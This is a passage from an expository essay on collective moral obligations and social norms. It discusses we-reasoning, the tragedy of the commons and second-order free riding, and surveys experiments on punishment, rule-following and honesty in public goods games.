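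Blomberg and Petersson therefore require only that the people involved have certain capacities. On their account, people have a collective obligation to do something if it would bring about the morally best available outcome, if they are able to do it together, and if each of them can, in the circumstances, see the situation from the group's point of view and reason about what the group ought to do. People can be able to do something together even when they are unwilling, just as a pianist and a flautist who refuse to play together are still able to play a duet.

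On this account, the group's obligation doesn't imply that any member is obliged to contribute. Neither neighbour has to run to a room where they will achieve nothing, though each may have a duty to try to persuade the other if there is a reasonable chance of success. The account explains blame after a failure well, but it is less useful to someone deciding what to do while others hold back, which is when most people would want guidance.

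Deliberating as a group also leaves some conflicts unresolved. In a variation with five children, each neighbour can save one child alone, or the two together can save three others. If morality allows people to give extra weight to rescues they carry out themselves, saving the one child is permissible from the individual's point of view but wrong from the group's. Blomberg and Petersson argue that no neutral point of view exists for choosing between the two. Following Bacharach, they also hold that people adopt the group's point of view because circumstances trigger it, not because they have weighed reasons for doing so. People may still be able to nudge themselves into it, much as someone who knows the trick can switch between seeing a duck and a rabbit in the same drawing. But advice to think as a group will work best on people who were already inclined to do so.

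### The activist's point of view

Blomberg and Petersson doubt that conclusions about two neighbours carry over to problems like global warming. Björnsson's *On individual and shared obligations* starts with those problems. A climate activist typically thinks that people together can largely avert catastrophe, that they therefore ought to, and that the activist ought to help, at least if the chance of success is high enough. Critics object that almost no individual can affect whether the world averts catastrophe, and that an unorganised crowd cannot have duties.

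Björnsson answers the second objection by arguing that people share an obligation to do something if it is morally important and would reliably happen if they all cared as much as morality can demand. For example, if rowdy teenagers near an elderly neighbour's bedroom each care enough about her sleep, they will keep fairly quiet and she will sleep, even if they never discuss it. No single teenager can ensure that she sleeps, but they share an obligation to let her sleep. In a second example, the teenagers have also chased a cat up a tree, and it takes two people to put up the ladder. If only one of them is willing to help, that teenager has no individual duty to rescue the cat, because one person cannot do it alone, but still shares the obligation with the others.

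Björnsson uses expected value, the value of each possible result weighted by its probability, to explain why a caring individual would bother with climate change. In one example, someone can keep a carcinogen out of a town where about 200 people carry a gene that puts them at risk. Exposure would raise their average risk of a deadly lung cancer from 50 to 52 per cent, which means four more expected deaths. Nobody could tell which deaths the exposure caused, but allowing it would plainly be wrong. One person's emissions likewise add a tiny risk for each of a vast number of people, and Björnsson argues that these risks are together worth avoiding. Some philosophers reject these assumptions, and Björnsson claims only to show that the activist's outlook is coherent.

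According to Björnsson, an activist starts from an issue, considers what large numbers of people could do about it, and then looks for ways in which one person can help. Björnsson distinguishes this from both individual reasoning and we-reasoning. It is more forgiving than we-reasoning because the activist can take account of how likely others are to act. It suits problems where small contributions add up, or where nobody knows how close the total is to a threshold, but it does little for one person pushing a log that takes five people to move.

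### Knowing the best pattern without knowing what others will do

We-reasoning solves the motivational problem for anyone who does it and acts on the result. In the token game, a we-reasoner contributes because the group does best if everyone contributes, but ends up with only 10 tokens if the other two are selfish. Blomberg and Petersson cite experiments in which people who identified with a group acted more in its interests. The experimenters created this identification through existing communities, a common fate or face-to-face discussion. Most of these conditions hold for people gathered round a log, but few hold for the world's carbon emitters.

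The epistemic problem is worse for a we-reasoner in some games than in others. Suppose a fraction *w* of people we-reason and the rest choose at random. In the burning building, the chance that the other person heads for the two children is then (1 + *w*)/2. This is never below one half, and Agnetha needs only one third, so she can we-reason whatever *w* is. In the stag hunt she would need a chance above two thirds, so *w* has to exceed one third. If everyone who doesn't we-reason plays safe and hunts hare, *w* has to exceed two thirds. Agnetha can work out by we-reasoning that hunting stag is the best joint choice, but she can't work out *w* that way.

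Blomberg and Petersson suggest that people in the same community probably tend to take the group's point of view in the same situations, which may entitle each to presume that the others will act. This is plausible at a fire but much less so where acting alone is dangerous. In East Germany, Schwenkenbecher recalls in *Getting Our Act Together*, the stakes of resistance were high, surveillance was pervasive, and protests took off only once there was a critical mass.

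Sometimes we-reasoning doesn't settle which pattern to follow. The three people at the heavy table, for example, have three equally good options for who keeps clear. In politics, people also disagree about what would be best. *Duties to Promote Just Institutions and the Citizenry as an Unorganized Group* argues that reasonable disagreement may undermine a collective duty to promote just institutions altogether, and may give citizens conflicting duties to contribute.

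### Whether a stable signal is already a norm

Defenders of we-reasoning can reply that people don't have to guess whether others are willing, because they can show one another. A hiker who puts both hands on the fallen tree gives the other a good reason to join in. Large, scattered groups need a more public signal. Schwenkenbecher argues in *Structural Injustice and Massively Shared Obligations* that the main requirement is a publicly known plan that makes each person's part clear, as a vaccination campaign does. She also cites social psychology research finding that people are more willing to contribute when they feel part of a group and hear that others are complying. But members of such groups may not be able to spread this information themselves, and often depend on governments or charities to do it.

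A signal is only useful if people have reason to believe it. In the burning building, neither neighbour could gain by misleading the other, so a shout of "the two children!" would be enough. In the token game, a selfish player gains by persuading conditional cooperators to contribute, so has a reason to promise a contribution and then keep the tokens. Promises help in that game only if enough players honour them even when they would gain more by breaking them.

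People might keep such promises out of private conviction. More often, perhaps, they keep them because they expect others to do the same and believe that others think they should. The signalling then relies on a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. A single shout at a fire is not a norm, and an established signal in a matching game can last without one because nobody gains by ignoring it. But where people are tempted to free-ride, a stable practice of signalling and following through will usually be a norm already, and participants will resent anyone who signals and then walks away. The reply therefore makes we-reasoning work in the hardest cases by reintroducing social norms.

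Through we-reasoning, people can still identify a pattern of behavior that nobody follows yet, which they can't do by following existing norms. Activists may then find that their best option is to work on a norm. In *Climate Obligations and Social Norms*, Collins argues that affluent people who want to act while governments do too little should focus on promoting norms, especially norms against fossil fuels.

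## The case for organisations and enforcement, and the cost of upholding a norm

An activist who promotes a norm does unpaid work that mostly benefits other people, and could leave it to someone else. Some writers conclude that a scattered group should first form a body, such as a committee, a cooperative or a state, that can make decisions and punish those who ignore them.

### Coercion by agreement

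The best-known version of this view comes from the ecologist Hardin (1968) in *The Tragedy of the Commons*. Hardin describes herders who share a pasture. The owner of an extra animal gets all the profit from it, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. Each herder therefore does better by adding animals, and together they ruin the pasture.

Hardin compares the herders to bank robbers, who treat a bank as if it were common land. Nobody would try to stop robbers only by appealing to their sense of responsibility. People agree to laws and penalties that bind everyone, including themselves, which Hardin calls mutual coercion. It can be mild, as with parking meters and fines. Taxpayers grumble, but they accept compulsory taxes because voluntary ones would favour people without a conscience.

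Hardin also thinks that appeals to conscience put people in an impossible position. Herders who are told to hold back for the common good may suspect that the others will condemn them openly if they refuse and laugh at them privately if they comply. This is a good objection to preaching at people one by one, but it has less force against an established norm, because holding back isn't foolish when nearly everyone else does it too.

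Hardin's argument is about what would work, while Kahn's *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm* asks what the herders owe one another. In Kahn's version, the herders depend on their sheep for food and clothing. A herder can be sure of not contributing to the damage only by removing every sheep, which would ruin the family and probably save no grass, since other people's sheep would eat it. Kahn concludes that morality doesn't demand this, only reasonable precautions like those people must take before letting off fireworks. For the herders, the reasonable precaution is to try to set up an agreement with some means of enforcing it.

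The philosopher Baylor Johnson had already derived a similar duty from a general obligation to promote the common good. Kahn adds that the herders have to make more effort than bystanders, because they would otherwise be contributing to a harm.

### Becoming a group that can act

Holly Lawford-Smith, another philosopher, starts from the claim that unorganised groups cannot have duties. Suppose three people find a broken-down car that will move only if all three push. Two dislike the driver and make clear they won't help. The third has no duty to push uselessly, and "the three of you ought to push" gives that person no guidance.

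Lawford-Smith accepts that some statements of this kind imply what each person ought to do. If a supermarket will ban plastic bags only if no customer objects, then each customer ought not to object. If every donation buys more mosquito nets, everyone ought to donate. But responding to climate change requires people to do many different things, and nobody has assigned who should do what.

The first of Lawford-Smith's two remedies is for people to become more responsive to one another, which means noticing goals that only several people can reach and fitting their own actions to what the others are doing. For example, a student who sees others painting signs for a protest starts fixing the signs to poles without being told. Such responsiveness could also have saved the victim in a case from the philosopher Virginia Held, in which one subway passenger strangles another while five strangers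 look on. None of the five could have stopped the attacker alone, but two or more together almost certainly could have.

Responsiveness works when people share a goal and can easily see what to do. Otherwise, Lawford-Smith recommends forming a collective agent, meaning a group with common goals, a procedure for assigning roles, and members who take the group's decisions into account when making their own. This standard isn't very demanding, because members don't always have to put the group first.

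Collins, too, reserves group duties for groups that can make decisions. *Group Duties* (2019) also considers claims that looser groups have duties. Conservatives across several countries share goals and are disposed to work together, but have no decision-making procedure. The states that make up the "international community" don't even share goals. When people say that one of these groups has a duty, Collins takes them to mean that each member has a duty to respond to the others with a view to achieving the result. The earlier *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* proposed a duty to help form a group that can act, which applies where morality calls for something only such a group could do. Once the group exists, it has the duty to do it.

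If people won't push a car, it is unclear why they would form a committee to push it. Lawford-Smith answers that the first steps involve little effort or risk and that one person can take them alone, for example by showing conditional willingness with a nod or by adding a name to an online list. There are exceptions, such as a police state, where a nod to the wrong person could be fatal. Lawford-Smith admits that willing people may still fail to agree on aims or roles, and that they are more likely to succeed where norms already establish who does what.

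Norms are also important in one of Lawford-Smith's own examples. Prisoners in a labour camp have all internalised the value of being ready to die for freedom. When one of them disobeys an order, the rest rise up, although they could not communicate beforehand. Lawford-Smith considers treating such people as already organised, by norms and common knowledge instead of leaders. If that is right, a norm can be one way for people to become a group that can act.

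### The same problem one level up

The main theoretical argument against relying on norms, known as the second-order free-rider problem, is that a norm is itself a shared good. Brennan and Pettit (2000), in *The Hidden Economy of Esteem*, trace this argument to James Buchanan, Anthony Heath, Michael Taylor and others. Suppose people drop litter even though they would all prefer clean streets. A norm against littering would help, but somebody would have to confront the litterers, which is unpleasant, and everyone would enjoy the cleaner streets whether or not they took part. If free riding explains why the streets are dirty, it should also explain why there is no effective norm against littering.

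The three-player token game shows how the problem depends on the size of the group. Suppose a contributor can pay 4 tokens to make a free rider lose 12. Free riding gains only 10, so the threat should deter it. But if the game is about to end, carrying out the threat only loses the contributor 4 tokens. If the game continues and the free rider reforms, each of the other two players gains 10 per round. Either would pay 4 tokens for that, but each would prefer the other to pay.

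Now suppose thirty people share the 30 tokens each contribution produces. One more contributor is then worth only 1 token per round to each of the others. Even if 4 tokens still bought a large enough penalty, a selfish punisher would profit only if the punished player started contributing and continued for at least five rounds.

Lovett replies that where a norm already exists, people who have internalised it are committed to criticising those who break it, so they don't need a separate incentive to enforce it.

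This reply doesn't help a group that has no norm to internalise, a case Lovett discusses in only one paragraph. People in Hobbes's state of nature, who share no norms, would have a collective obligation to create some. Each would be obliged to do a fair share of the work, perhaps by campaigning for a norm or by following it before others do. They would also have to judge which norms would be good and which they could realistically establish.

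Establishing a new norm faces the same motivational and epistemic problems as any other task. A disposition to adopt the norms of one's group gives nobody a motive to start a new one, and where the existing norm is bad, it inclines people to follow that norm. Early followers also lose the most. On a lake where everyone else is careless, the first careful fisher gets a payoff of 0 instead of 3. This weakens Lovett's claim that norms are often the only means of meeting collective obligations, because people don't yet have adequate norms for some of the most serious ones, such as averting climate change.

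Organisations face this problem too. Someone has to call the first meeting, draft the rules and pay the inspector, and each of Hardin's herders would rather somebody else did it. An industry that tries to regulate itself is in the same position. Once an organisation exists, though, it can collect a levy and hire people to do the enforcing. The advantage of a norm is that it takes less effort to uphold as it succeeds. When hardly anyone drops litter, people who are willing to confront litterers rarely have to. The dispute is then about how great a burden enforcement places on the people who do it, and whether they will bear it.

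### Esteem and disesteem

In *The Economy of Esteem*, Brennan and Pettit answer that some enforcement requires no sacrifice. People want others to think well of them. A passer-by who sees someone drop a wrapper thinks less of that person without deciding to and without giving anything up. If the litterer cares what others think, the bad opinion is itself a penalty. Because the system relies on these spontaneous reactions, it takes little effort to run. Brennan and Pettit also point out that people can't trade esteem, so the litterer can't buy back the good opinion.

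On the fishing lake, a fisher who feels no guilt takes care only if the expected penalty for carelessness exceeds 3 − 2*p*, where *p* is the fisher's estimate of the chance that the other fisher is careful. Suppose the fisher has ten neighbours, and the bad opinion of each is as unpleasant as losing 0.4. If all ten are sure to learn of any breach, the penalty is 4, which is enough even for a fisher who is certain that the other will be careless. If each neighbour has only a one-in-ten chance of learning of it, the expected penalty is 0.4, which is too little even for a fisher who is certain that the other will be careful.

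A court can make up for poor detection by raising the fine, but neighbours can't decide to despise someone ten times as much, because their reactions are spontaneous. Disesteem takes no money or effort, but it reaches only conduct that people see or hear about. Brennan and Pettit (2004) accept in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet* that people who use pseudonyms can soften disesteem by changing their names or keeping their audiences apart, but they argue that esteem still matters online.

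Esteem also depends on people already approving of the conduct. *Corporations in the Economy of Esteem*, which Pettit co-wrote, lists among the conditions for esteem a common belief that everyone benefits when people meet certain burdensome standards. This limits what esteem can do for a new norm. Someone who starts picking up litter may win admiration and imitators if others privately disapprove of litter but have never said so, but will just look odd if nobody minds it. People also gain little esteem for doing good if they seem to do it only for their reputation.

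### Punishing those who fail to punish

People who openly rebuke or fine others do lose something by it. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a computer simulation to test whether a norm would survive if people also risked punishment for failing to punish. He called this second rule a metanorm. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the simulation, in which twenty players each get four chances per generation to defect.

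| Event | Effect on payoffs |
|---|---|
| A player defects | +3 for the defector, −1 for each of the other 19 |
| Someone punishes the defector | −9 for the defector, −2 for the punisher |
| Someone punishes a player who saw the defection and did nothing | −9 for that player, −2 for the punisher |

Before each choice, the program draws a number *S* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that any given player will see a defection. Each player has a boldness level and defects when *S* is below it. Each also has a vengefulness level, the probability that the player will punish a defection they see. Players with unusually high payoffs leave two copies in the next generation, and those with unusually low payoffs leave none. The copies occasionally mutate at random.

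Axelrod first ran the simulation without the punishment in the last row. Five runs of 100 generations ended very differently, but he concluded that the norm would usually collapse. When he added the metanorm, the norm became established in all five runs. Each player had a single level of vengefulness for both kinds of punishment, so players who punished defectors also punished those who let defections pass.

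Galan and Izquierdo ran each version 1,000 times, for up to a million generations. They confirmed that the norm almost always collapses without the metanorm. With the metanorm, the norm was nearly always in force after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed in the long run.

The payoffs help to explain why players end up defecting only when others are very unlikely to see them. Suppose everyone always punishes a defection they see. A defector gains 3 while each rival loses 1, which gives the defector a lead of 4. But if each rival has a chance *S* of seeing the defection, the defector can expect to lose 9 × 19 × *S*, or 171*S*, in punishments, while each rival can expect to lose 2*S* by punishing. The lead disappears when 169*S* = 4, which means *S* is about 2.4 per cent.

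A player who does see such a defection and ignores it is also very unlikely to be caught. Ignoring it saves 2 and risks punishment by 18 others, an expected loss of 162*S*, so it is worthwhile whenever *S* is below about 1.2 per cent. Once boldness has fallen low enough, players who punish therefore do worse than those who don't, so vengefulness declines and defection returns. Chance also contributes, because nothing stops vengefulness from drifting downwards when nobody defects for a while.

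The result also depends heavily on the size of the payoffs. People may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting, but they rarely grumble at others for not complaining. Galan and Izquierdo therefore divided both numbers in the last row by ten, and the norm collapsed quickly. Surprisingly, when they raised a defector's gain from 3 to 10, the norm survived in almost all runs. Players then defected more often and more openly, so those who failed to punish were easier to catch. Changing the rule that decides which players leave copies could also reverse Axelrod's result.

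A million generations is far longer than any society keeps the same rules, so the long-run collapse does not predict what a real society would do. The quick collapse under milder payoffs is stronger evidence against the idea that metanorms solve the second-order problem. Another replication gave Axelrod more support, finding that norms emerged more efficiently when players could have separate tendencies to punish defectors and to punish those who failed to punish them. Galan and Izquierdo had expected the norm to fail without a strong link between the two tendencies. The simulations show that metanorms can work, but they give little evidence of how often, because the results depend so much on details of this kind.

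### People who pay to punish strangers

Players in Axelrod's model become vengeful only if vengefulness raises their payoffs. Fehr and Gächter (2002) found in *Altruistic punishment in humans* that real people sometimes punish when they have nothing to gain. They put 240 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per round. Every token a student contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group as a whole gained 0.6. The students played six rounds in which they could punish one another and six in which they could not. A punisher paid 1 token to take 3 from another student. No two students were in the same group twice, so punishers could not benefit if the students they punished contributed more later.

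Without punishment, contributions fell, and by the last round about three quarters of the students gave 5 tokens or fewer. With punishment, contributions rose, and by the last round more than three quarters gave at least 15. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger at free riders.

A student who contributed nothing ended up 12 tokens better off than if they had contributed all 20. The other three could wipe out that gain by spending 4 tokens between them, a little over 1 each. But each token spent on punishment reduced the group's total by 4 tokens, while each extra token contributed raised it by only 0.6. A token of punishment therefore had to raise contributions by nearly 7 tokens to make up for the loss, so a group benefits much more from a threat that people rarely have to carry out than from constant punishment.

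These results seriously weaken the second-order objection, which rests on the assumption that people won't pay to enforce a rule unless they gain from it. Students who contributed but left the punishing to others kept more tokens, so the temptation to do this remains, but many people resist it when they are angry.

The experimenters also made punishing unusually easy. They told everyone exactly what each group member had contributed, whereas people with faulty information can end up punishing contributors. They also let students punish anonymously, and nobody could take revenge on a punisher in a later round. Someone who confronts a litterer in the street has no such protection. The laboratory was in this sense already a small institution, because it kept records and protected those who enforced the rules.

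### Villages that pay their own inspectors

Some communities have built institutions like this for themselves. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described many of them in *Governing the Commons* (1990) and later won a Nobel Prize in economics for this work. Herders don't have to choose between private ownership and control from above. Many communities manage shared resources through shared norms and institutions in which the users take part, according to an essay about Ostrom in the magazine Comment.

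In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule recorded in 1517 forbade villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined those who broke the rule and kept half of each fine, so he earned money by enforcing it. Elsewhere, farmers who take turns with irrigation water monitor one another with almost no effort, because the next in line is already waiting and wants the current user to stop on time. Both arrangements reduce the second-order problem by giving someone a personal reason to enforce the rule.

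Ostrom also found that successful communities tended to use graduated sanctions, light for a first or minor offence and heavier for repeated or serious ones. A small fine shows an offender that others are watching and reassures conditional cooperators that cheating gets noticed, though it would deter few people who were determined to cheat. A family that breaks the rule once in a desperate year can pay the fine and remain a member in good standing.

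The villagers needed norms as well. In a passage that Comment quotes, Ostrom says that someone who has strongly internalised a norm of keeping promises feels shame and guilt when they break a promise, and that others who share the norm will also censure them. Guilt and fines together can keep a fisher careful when neither would alone. Suppose that a fisher who breaks a norm of care feels guilt equivalent to a loss of 1, and also faces an even chance of a fine of 2, an expected loss of another 1. With only one of these, the fisher stays careless at any level of trust *p* below 1, but with both, the fisher takes care whenever *p* is above one half. Inspections may also raise *p* by showing each fisher that the others are careful.

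This is strong evidence that norms and organisations are not strict alternatives. Hardin was right that successful commons usually have enforcement, but the users can often provide it themselves, and they comply partly because they think they should. Badly designed enforcement can do harm. The essay also describes a study of ranchers in Shasta County, California, by the legal scholar Robert Ellickson. He warned that lawmakers who don't understand informal cooperation may create more law and less order.

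Ostrom's cases were small in scale, however. Each was within one country and involved 50 to 15,000 people, most of whom depended heavily on the resource. Some of the communities she studied also failed. Ellickson's ranchers could keep order without much law because they had continuing relationships, reliable information about one another's past behaviour, and enough power to retaliate. Most of the world's carbon emitters will never meet and know almost nothing about one another's conduct.

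## Whether norms hold when nobody can check who complies

People who know almost nothing about one another's conduct can break a norm undetected. A hidden breach brings no fine or loss of esteem, so the only penalty left is the one people impose on themselves. Many contributions to collective obligations are hard for others to see, such as declaring all of one's income or saving water at home. If norms don't hold in such cases, some people stop contributing, and the rest can no longer count on them to do their part.

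### The tax cheat whom nobody catches

Lovett treats secrecy as an objection to the fair-share theory. In a society with a norm of paying taxes in full, someone might receive some income in cash, leave it off the tax return and tell nobody. Nobody else would become less willing to pay, and the evader could go on criticising other evaders. If people ought to comply because compliance helps to maintain a good norm, the theory seems to permit this kind of evasion.

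Lovett answers that people have a duty to internalise the norm, because internalising supports it most robustly. Someone who has taken "pay your taxes in full" as a personal standard doesn't evade tax in secret. A secret evader has therefore failed in this duty, even if the evasion didn't damage the norm.

An objector might then propose an evader who has internalised a slightly different rule, which is to pay in full unless nobody could ever find out. This person pays every tax that others can trace and helps to shame open evaders, so the secret evasion doesn't seem to weaken the norm. Lovett could respond by citing the definition of a fair share as a contribution that would be enough if everyone made a similar one. If everyone with untraceable income kept the tax on it, public services would lose the money, however strong the norm looked. By that definition, the secret evader gives less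 than a fair share, even though one evader makes little difference.

The reply is about what people owe, but Lovett's solution to the epistemic problem depends on what they will do. As on the fishing lake, people can rely on unseen contributions only if enough others follow the norm regardless of what anyone else does.

### Obeying a pointless rule alone

*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports experiments on rule-following with 14,034 participants, most of them recruited online in the United States. In the basic task, each participant moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then to a finishing line. They started with the equivalent of one US dollar and lost five cents every second. The light turned green after 12 seconds. The instructions said that the rule was to wait for green, but that participants would earn most by moving as fast as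 possible. Each participant did the task alone, nobody punished those who jumped the light, and jumping it harmed no one. Those who waited gave up about half of what they could have earned.

Of the 4,970 participants who went straight to the task, 70.0 per cent waited. Another 2,762 first had to answer questions about what they would earn by waiting and by jumping the light, and 57.8 per cent of them waited. Some of the larger group therefore probably waited out of habit or inattention, which had less effect once people thought about the money. But habits formed at real traffic lights can't explain all of the obedience, because 59.7 per cent also obeyed in an abstract version, where the rule was to wait in a grey area until a cross disappeared.

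Participants might have waited because they respected the rule, or because of what they expected other people to do and think. Even a pointless rule creates such expectations. When the researchers asked 95 other people to guess what percentage of participants had obeyed, the median guess was 60 per cent. In a separate group of 99 people, about 90 per cent thought that most others would consider jumping the light inappropriate.

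To separate respect for the rule from these expectations, the researchers asked 159 new participants to decide what to do in each of five cases. In the first case, at most 20 per cent of other people obeyed, and in the last, more than 80 per cent did.

| How participants responded to other people's obedience | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Obeyed in all five cases | 20% |
| Disobeyed in all five cases | 34% |
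| Obeyed once enough others did | 31% |
| Showed no consistent pattern | 15% |

The results were similar when the cases varied how many others disapproved of breaking the rule. In those cases, 19 per cent always obeyed, 29 per cent never did, and 30 per cent obeyed once enough others disapproved.

Lovett's description of people who keep a norm as their own standard fits the fifth of participants who always obeyed the rule. Bicchieri's conditional preferences fit the somewhat larger group who obeyed once enough others did. About a third disobeyed the rule regardless of what others did, which counts against the claim that human beings follow norms by nature.

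However, a pointless rule is a harsh test of that claim, because norms that help to meet collective obligations serve a purpose. In a later experiment with about 2,000 participants, Gächter and colleagues arranged that jumping the light would, in some cases, cancel a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross. Compliance rose only from 55 to 61 per cent, but the share of people who would comply whatever they believed about others rose from about a quarter to 39 per cent. Norms that serve a purpose may therefore have many more unconditional followers than the table suggests.

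Compliance may also be lower outside the laboratory. Participants gave up about half a dollar to follow the rule, and someone willing to do that might not give up a month's income. The software also recorded every move, so participants were not strictly unobserved, although it could not link their moves to their names. Some may have waited to please the experimenter who had set the rule. Gächter and colleagues accept this, but reply that obeying a demand because someone has made it is what they wanted to study.

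### Where partial compliance settles

Seeing other people break a norm reduces compliance more than seeing them follow it increases compliance. More than 7,000 participants did the traffic light task once alone and then again while watching the recorded movements of one to six earlier participants. A comparison group did it alone both times, and 77.2 per cent waited on the second attempt. Watching people who all waited made almost no difference. When participants watched at least two people and one of them jumped the light, compliance fell by about 8 percentage points. After watching six people all jump the light, 55 per cent still waited.

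Participants who had watched people jump the light were still more likely to jump it themselves when they were alone again. In a separate experiment, seeing others break the rule didn't change how appropriate people thought it was to obey, but it made disobeying seem less bad. A summary from the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, *If others abide by the rule, I follow suit* (2021), describes the same pattern and concludes that people's readiness to follow rules is valuable and needs guarding.

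Free riders who act in secret escape blame, but they also don't set a bad example. In that respect, a hidden breach does less damage to a norm than an open one. When people can't see one another's conduct, they have to guess how many others comply, and a single scandal may change everyone's guess.

A simple calculation, which Gächter and colleagues do not make, illustrates where such guesses might settle. In two of their experiments combined, 36 per cent of participants complied if at most a fifth of others did, and 60 per cent if more than four fifths did. Suppose these figures correspond to expecting 10 and 90 per cent compliance, and that compliance rises in a straight line between them. Then, if people expect *x* per cent of others to comply, 33 + 0.3*x* per cent will comply.

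If people initially expect 90 per cent compliance, 60 per cent comply. Once they learn this and expect 60 per cent, compliance falls to 51 per cent, then to about 48, and settles at about 47, where expected and actual compliance are equal. If people initially expect only 10 per cent, compliance starts at 36 per cent, rises to 44 and then 46, and settles at the same level.

On these figures, a norm partly holds when nobody can check who complies. In the token game, by contrast, identical conditional cooperators could end up with either everyone or no one contributing. In the illustration, some people always comply, some never do, and the rest switch at different levels of trust, so a ten-point fall in trust reduces compliance by only three points. Compliance could still collapse in a population that reacted more sharply to lost trust.

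The same calculation shows that temptation can reduce compliance by more than its direct effect. If a bigger reward for cheating lowers compliance by 20 percentage points at every level of expectation, compliance settles at about 19 per cent, nearly 29 points lower than before, because each person who stops complying also lowers what others expect. These numbers are not forecasts. In the basic task, where participants had only their own guesses to go on, compliance was higher than 47 per cent.

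The benefit of 47 per cent compliance depends on the obligation. If 47 per cent of Parfit's altruists poured their water into the cart, each wounded man would get nearly half a pint. If each of the five people around the log had a 47 per cent chance of lifting, all five would lift only about 2 per cent of the time. When nobody can check compliance, norms are therefore much better suited to obligations where every contribution helps than to those where one failure ruins the result.

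### Lies that nobody can detect

In one common kind of honesty experiment, even the researchers can't tell who complied. Participants roll a die in private and receive more money for reporting a higher number. Anyone may roll a six, so no single report proves a lie. But honest reports average 3.5, so a higher average shows that some people lied.

Gächter and colleagues cite research in which people gave up about 75 per cent of what they could have gained by cheating in honesty tasks. In a task that pays one dollar for each point reported on a die roll, this would mean an average report of about 4.1, when everyone could have claimed 6. People gave up 48 per cent of their possible earnings in the traffic light task and 28 per cent in dictator games, in which one person decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. The tasks differ too much for an exact ranking, but people seem to give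 up more to avoid lying than to be generous.

This is good evidence for Lovett's view that people can follow an internalised norm even when nobody is watching. But the average is consistent with either a quarter of people lying as much as they could or most people lying a little. Honesty is also an unusually favourable example, because nearly everyone learns the norm as a child and hears it repeated throughout life. People would not have had that lifelong exposure to a recently established norm about fair shares of some new burden.

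### When punishment often misses free riders

Where people's own standards are not enough, a group might also punish the breaches it discovers. Gächter and colleagues tested this by keeping the Red Cross donation and adding a chance that a participant who jumped the light would lose all earnings from the task. A 10 per cent chance, at which jumping the light still paid on average, barely raised compliance, from 61 to 62 per cent. A 90 per cent chance raised it to 78 per cent. Sousa (2010) similarly found that punishment could not promote cooperation in a public goods game when free riders often escaped it.

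In the token game, punishment has to outweigh the 10 tokens that a player gains by free riding. Let *d* be the chance that a free rider is punished, *e* the chance that a contributor is punished by mistake, and *F* the number of tokens a punished player loses. A selfish player does better by contributing only if (*d* − *e*) × *F* is greater than 10. If every free rider is punished and no contributor is, *F* only has to exceed 10. It has to be larger when more free riders escape punishment, as with the fines on the fishing lake.

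In the formula, letting one free rider in ten escape raises the necessary penalty from 10 to about 11, and so does punishing one contributor in ten. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2016), in *Judicial error and cooperation*, found that when an authority punishing free riders made mistakes, these two kinds of error undermined cooperation equally. Participants preferred errors that let free riders off, but according to the 2014 version of the study, no more strongly than people trying to maximize their earnings would. Rizzolli and Stanca (2009), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, argue on theoretical grounds that convicting the innocent could do more harm than acquitting the guilty if people dislike risk, feel losses more keenly than gains, or care about fair procedure.

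Reputation may allow a group to sustain cooperation with fewer observations. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) models a population in which people help those with a good reputation. If observers see only some of what people do, the conditions for cooperation stay the same, because reputations change less often and each observed act matters more. Cooperation becomes harder if people sometimes don't know the reputation of the person they could help. So a group that rarely detects breaches may still sustain cooperation if everyone hears about the ones it does detect.

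A related model, *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (2024), gives more support to punishment than Sousa's experiment does. In the model, norms with costly punishment are the most efficient stable arrangement in a broad range of conditions, particularly when free riding is hard to detect. Both models examine which strategies could survive in the long run, but they don't establish whether real people would adopt those strategies or how people would react to undeserved punishment.

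### Punishing the wrong people

Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, studied that reaction with 339 students in Australia. The students played the three-person token game for 50 rounds in fixed groups. In half of the versions, they saw exactly who had contributed. In the others, each contribution had a 10 per cent chance of appearing to the group as a failure to contribute. The experiment therefore tests what happens when people enforce a norm without knowing for certain who broke it. It doesn't directly test what happens when people can cheat unseen, because free riders always appeared as free riders.

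Ambrus and Greiner also varied the punishment. Some groups had none. In others, a student could pay 1 token to take 3 away from another student, but no more than the other student had earned that round. In the rest, a student could pay 1 token to take away 6, with no such limit. The table gives averages per round. A student would earn 20 tokens if nobody contributed or punished, and 30 if everybody contributed and nobody punished.

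| | Contribution, accurate records | Contribution, faulty records | Net earnings, accurate records | Net earnings, faulty records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.59 | 4.04 | 22.80 | 22.02 |
| Regular punishment (1 takes 3) | 12.40 | 9.60 | 23.66 | 19.10 |
| Strong punishment (1 takes 6) | 17.61 | 16.04 | 25.45 | 23.48 |

Punishment raised contributions significantly whether or not the records were accurate, and strong punishment raised them more than regular punishment did. Faulty records lowered contributions significantly only under strong punishment.

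Groups with strong punishment earned significantly more than groups with none when records were accurate, but no more when records were faulty, because the cost of punishing used up the gains from cooperation. Students with regular punishment and faulty records earned 19.10, less than if everyone had kept their tokens and punished no one. In a regression analysis, regular punishment significantly reduced earnings when records were faulty. A simpler test of group averages showed no significant difference between regular punishment and none, but did show that groups earned more with strong punishment than with regular punishment.

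By the formula above, the faulty records should hardly have mattered, since they raise the necessary penalty only from 10 tokens to about 11. They mattered because of how people responded to punishment. Free riders tended to contribute more after being punished, but contributors tended to contribute less. Contributors with a false record cut back less than those punished despite a correct record, perhaps because they could blame the error. But on balance, punishment still made them less likely to contribute in the next round. Ambrus and Greiner relate this to research by Hopfensitz and Reuben, who found that punishment encourages cooperation when it makes people feel shame or guilt, but not when it makes them angry.

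False accusations also add up quickly. In a group where all three students contribute, at least one appears to be a free rider in about 27 per cent of rounds. Over 50 rounds, each student can expect five false accusations. Even a group in which everyone complies would therefore often see apparent breaches and have to decide each time whether to punish.

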